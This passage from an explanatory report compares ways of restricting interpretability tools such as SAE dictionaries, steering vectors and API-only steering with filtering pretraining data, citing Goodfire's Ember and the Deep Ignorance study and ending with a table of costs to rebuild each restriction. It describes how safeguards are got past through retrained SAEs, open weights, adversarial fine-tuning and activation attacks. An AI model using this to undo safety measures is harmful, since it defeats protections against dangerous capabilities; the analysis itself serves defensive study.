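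Restrictions plausibly deter casual users, but the effect is hard to measure from the research above. The people who trained new SAEs or built steering vectors were mostly researchers, so their work shows what is possible for someone who tries, not how many people would try. Casual users can also download SAEs that amateurs and small projects now publish on Hugging Face, without knowing how to train one. *AxBench* suggests that steering offers little to someone who wants ordinary changes in style, since prompting works better. Deterrence would then matter mainly for behaviour that the model refuses when asked.

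An operator could find better evidence in its own records, for example by counting how many blocked users try again. Goodfire listed Ember's safety measures, but the list doesn't show how many people those measures turned away.

The evidence that restrictions prevent accidental exposure is better, because it follows from how the artifacts work. Someone who downloads a model or a decoder matrix sees only numbers until they run text through it, and recreating an offensive page takes deliberate effort. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the entries in its 70B dictionary, so someone jumping to random entries in the full version would have landed on one of the removed entries about once in 29 clicks. The rate of accidental exposure would be lower, because the removed entries include dead features, which have nothing to show.

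A warning in front of the examples would give visitors the same protection without deleting the feature.

The strongest remaining reason to filter a hosted model is that an operator controls what its own servers produce. A company that filters answers reduces the amount of harmful text it produces, whatever people do with their own copies of Llama. Its customers may also pass the answers on to users who never asked for a steered model. However, the benefit depends on the filters working, and Korznikov and colleagues found gaps in Ember's filters when they tested it.

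### Changing the model instead of the artifact

These restrictions don't change the model. A developer can instead change what the weights contain, most directly by filtering the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. If that text has no documents about a dangerous subject, the model has less material to learn it from.

In the two-number example, a model that had never seen pirate speech might compute (3, 0) for both pirate and plain sentences. The average difference between the two would then be (0, 0), and neither a new SAE nor a steering vector could find a direction the model had never learned. Deleting the pirate feature from the dictionary, however, leaves the model's activation for pirate sentences at (3, 2).

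*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested how well such filtering lasts by training models on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats, then trying to restore the missing ability through further training, called adversarial fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, and were more resistant than the other models in every comparison but one. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also left their scores on the biological-threat tests unchanged.

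That last result matters because people who download a model often train it further for innocent reasons. The same researchers tested circuit breakers, a safeguard that changes how an already trained model represents dangerous subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened circuit breakers even when they were combined with a second method. Combining filtering with these safeguards gave stronger protection than filtering alone.

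The exception concerns attacks on the model's activations, so it is the closest case to steering. These attacks were surprisingly effective when the researchers tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but not when they used a cloze test, in which the model has to complete a statement without seeing a list of options. The attacks might have helped the models guess among the options without restoring the knowledge, but the test results alone aren't enough to tell.

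Developers have to filter data before training, so filtering can't be applied to a Llama model that people downloaded last year. It also removes knowledge for every user, including those with good reasons to want it, whereas a redacted dictionary affects only the people who use that dictionary. Filtered models resisted the amount of fine-tuning that the researchers tried, but they might not resist more.

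### The restrictions compared

The last row of this table is not a restriction on an artifact and is there for contrast.

| Restriction | Closed weights | Open weights | Cost of rebuilding | What is still gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld examples and labels | Holds, because outsiders can't see which texts activate a feature | Fails if the encoder is public | Running about a million tokens through the model, or more for rare features | Readers don't come across offensive text by accident |
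| Removed features | Holds, but outsiders couldn't have steered with them anyway | Weak for Llama 3.1 8B and stronger for Llama 3.3 70B | Little if another dictionary exists; otherwise about a day on eight TPUv3 chips, plus the cost of the activations. For a known concept, a set of examples may be enough | Offensive labels and obviously abusive controls stay out of a product |
| Moderated explorer | Holds if the dictionary is private | Fails if the dictionary is public | A private copy of the site and the text to fill it | Visitors are less likely to see something they didn't look for |
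| Steering only through an API | Holds as far as the operator's checks work | Fails for anyone who can run the model | About 16 GB of GPU memory for Llama 3.1 8B, and 141 GB for Llama 3.3 70B | The operator can keep its own servers from writing harmful answers |
| Remote execution | Protects the weights, apart from what the results reveal | Protects nothing secret | For Llama 3.1 405B, three to six H200 GPUs | Shared hardware, with some control over who uses the largest models |
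| Filtered pretraining data | The model itself lacks the knowledge | Held in most of the tests in *Deep Ignorance* | More than the 300 million tokens of fine-tuning tested | Protection that stays with every downloaded copy |
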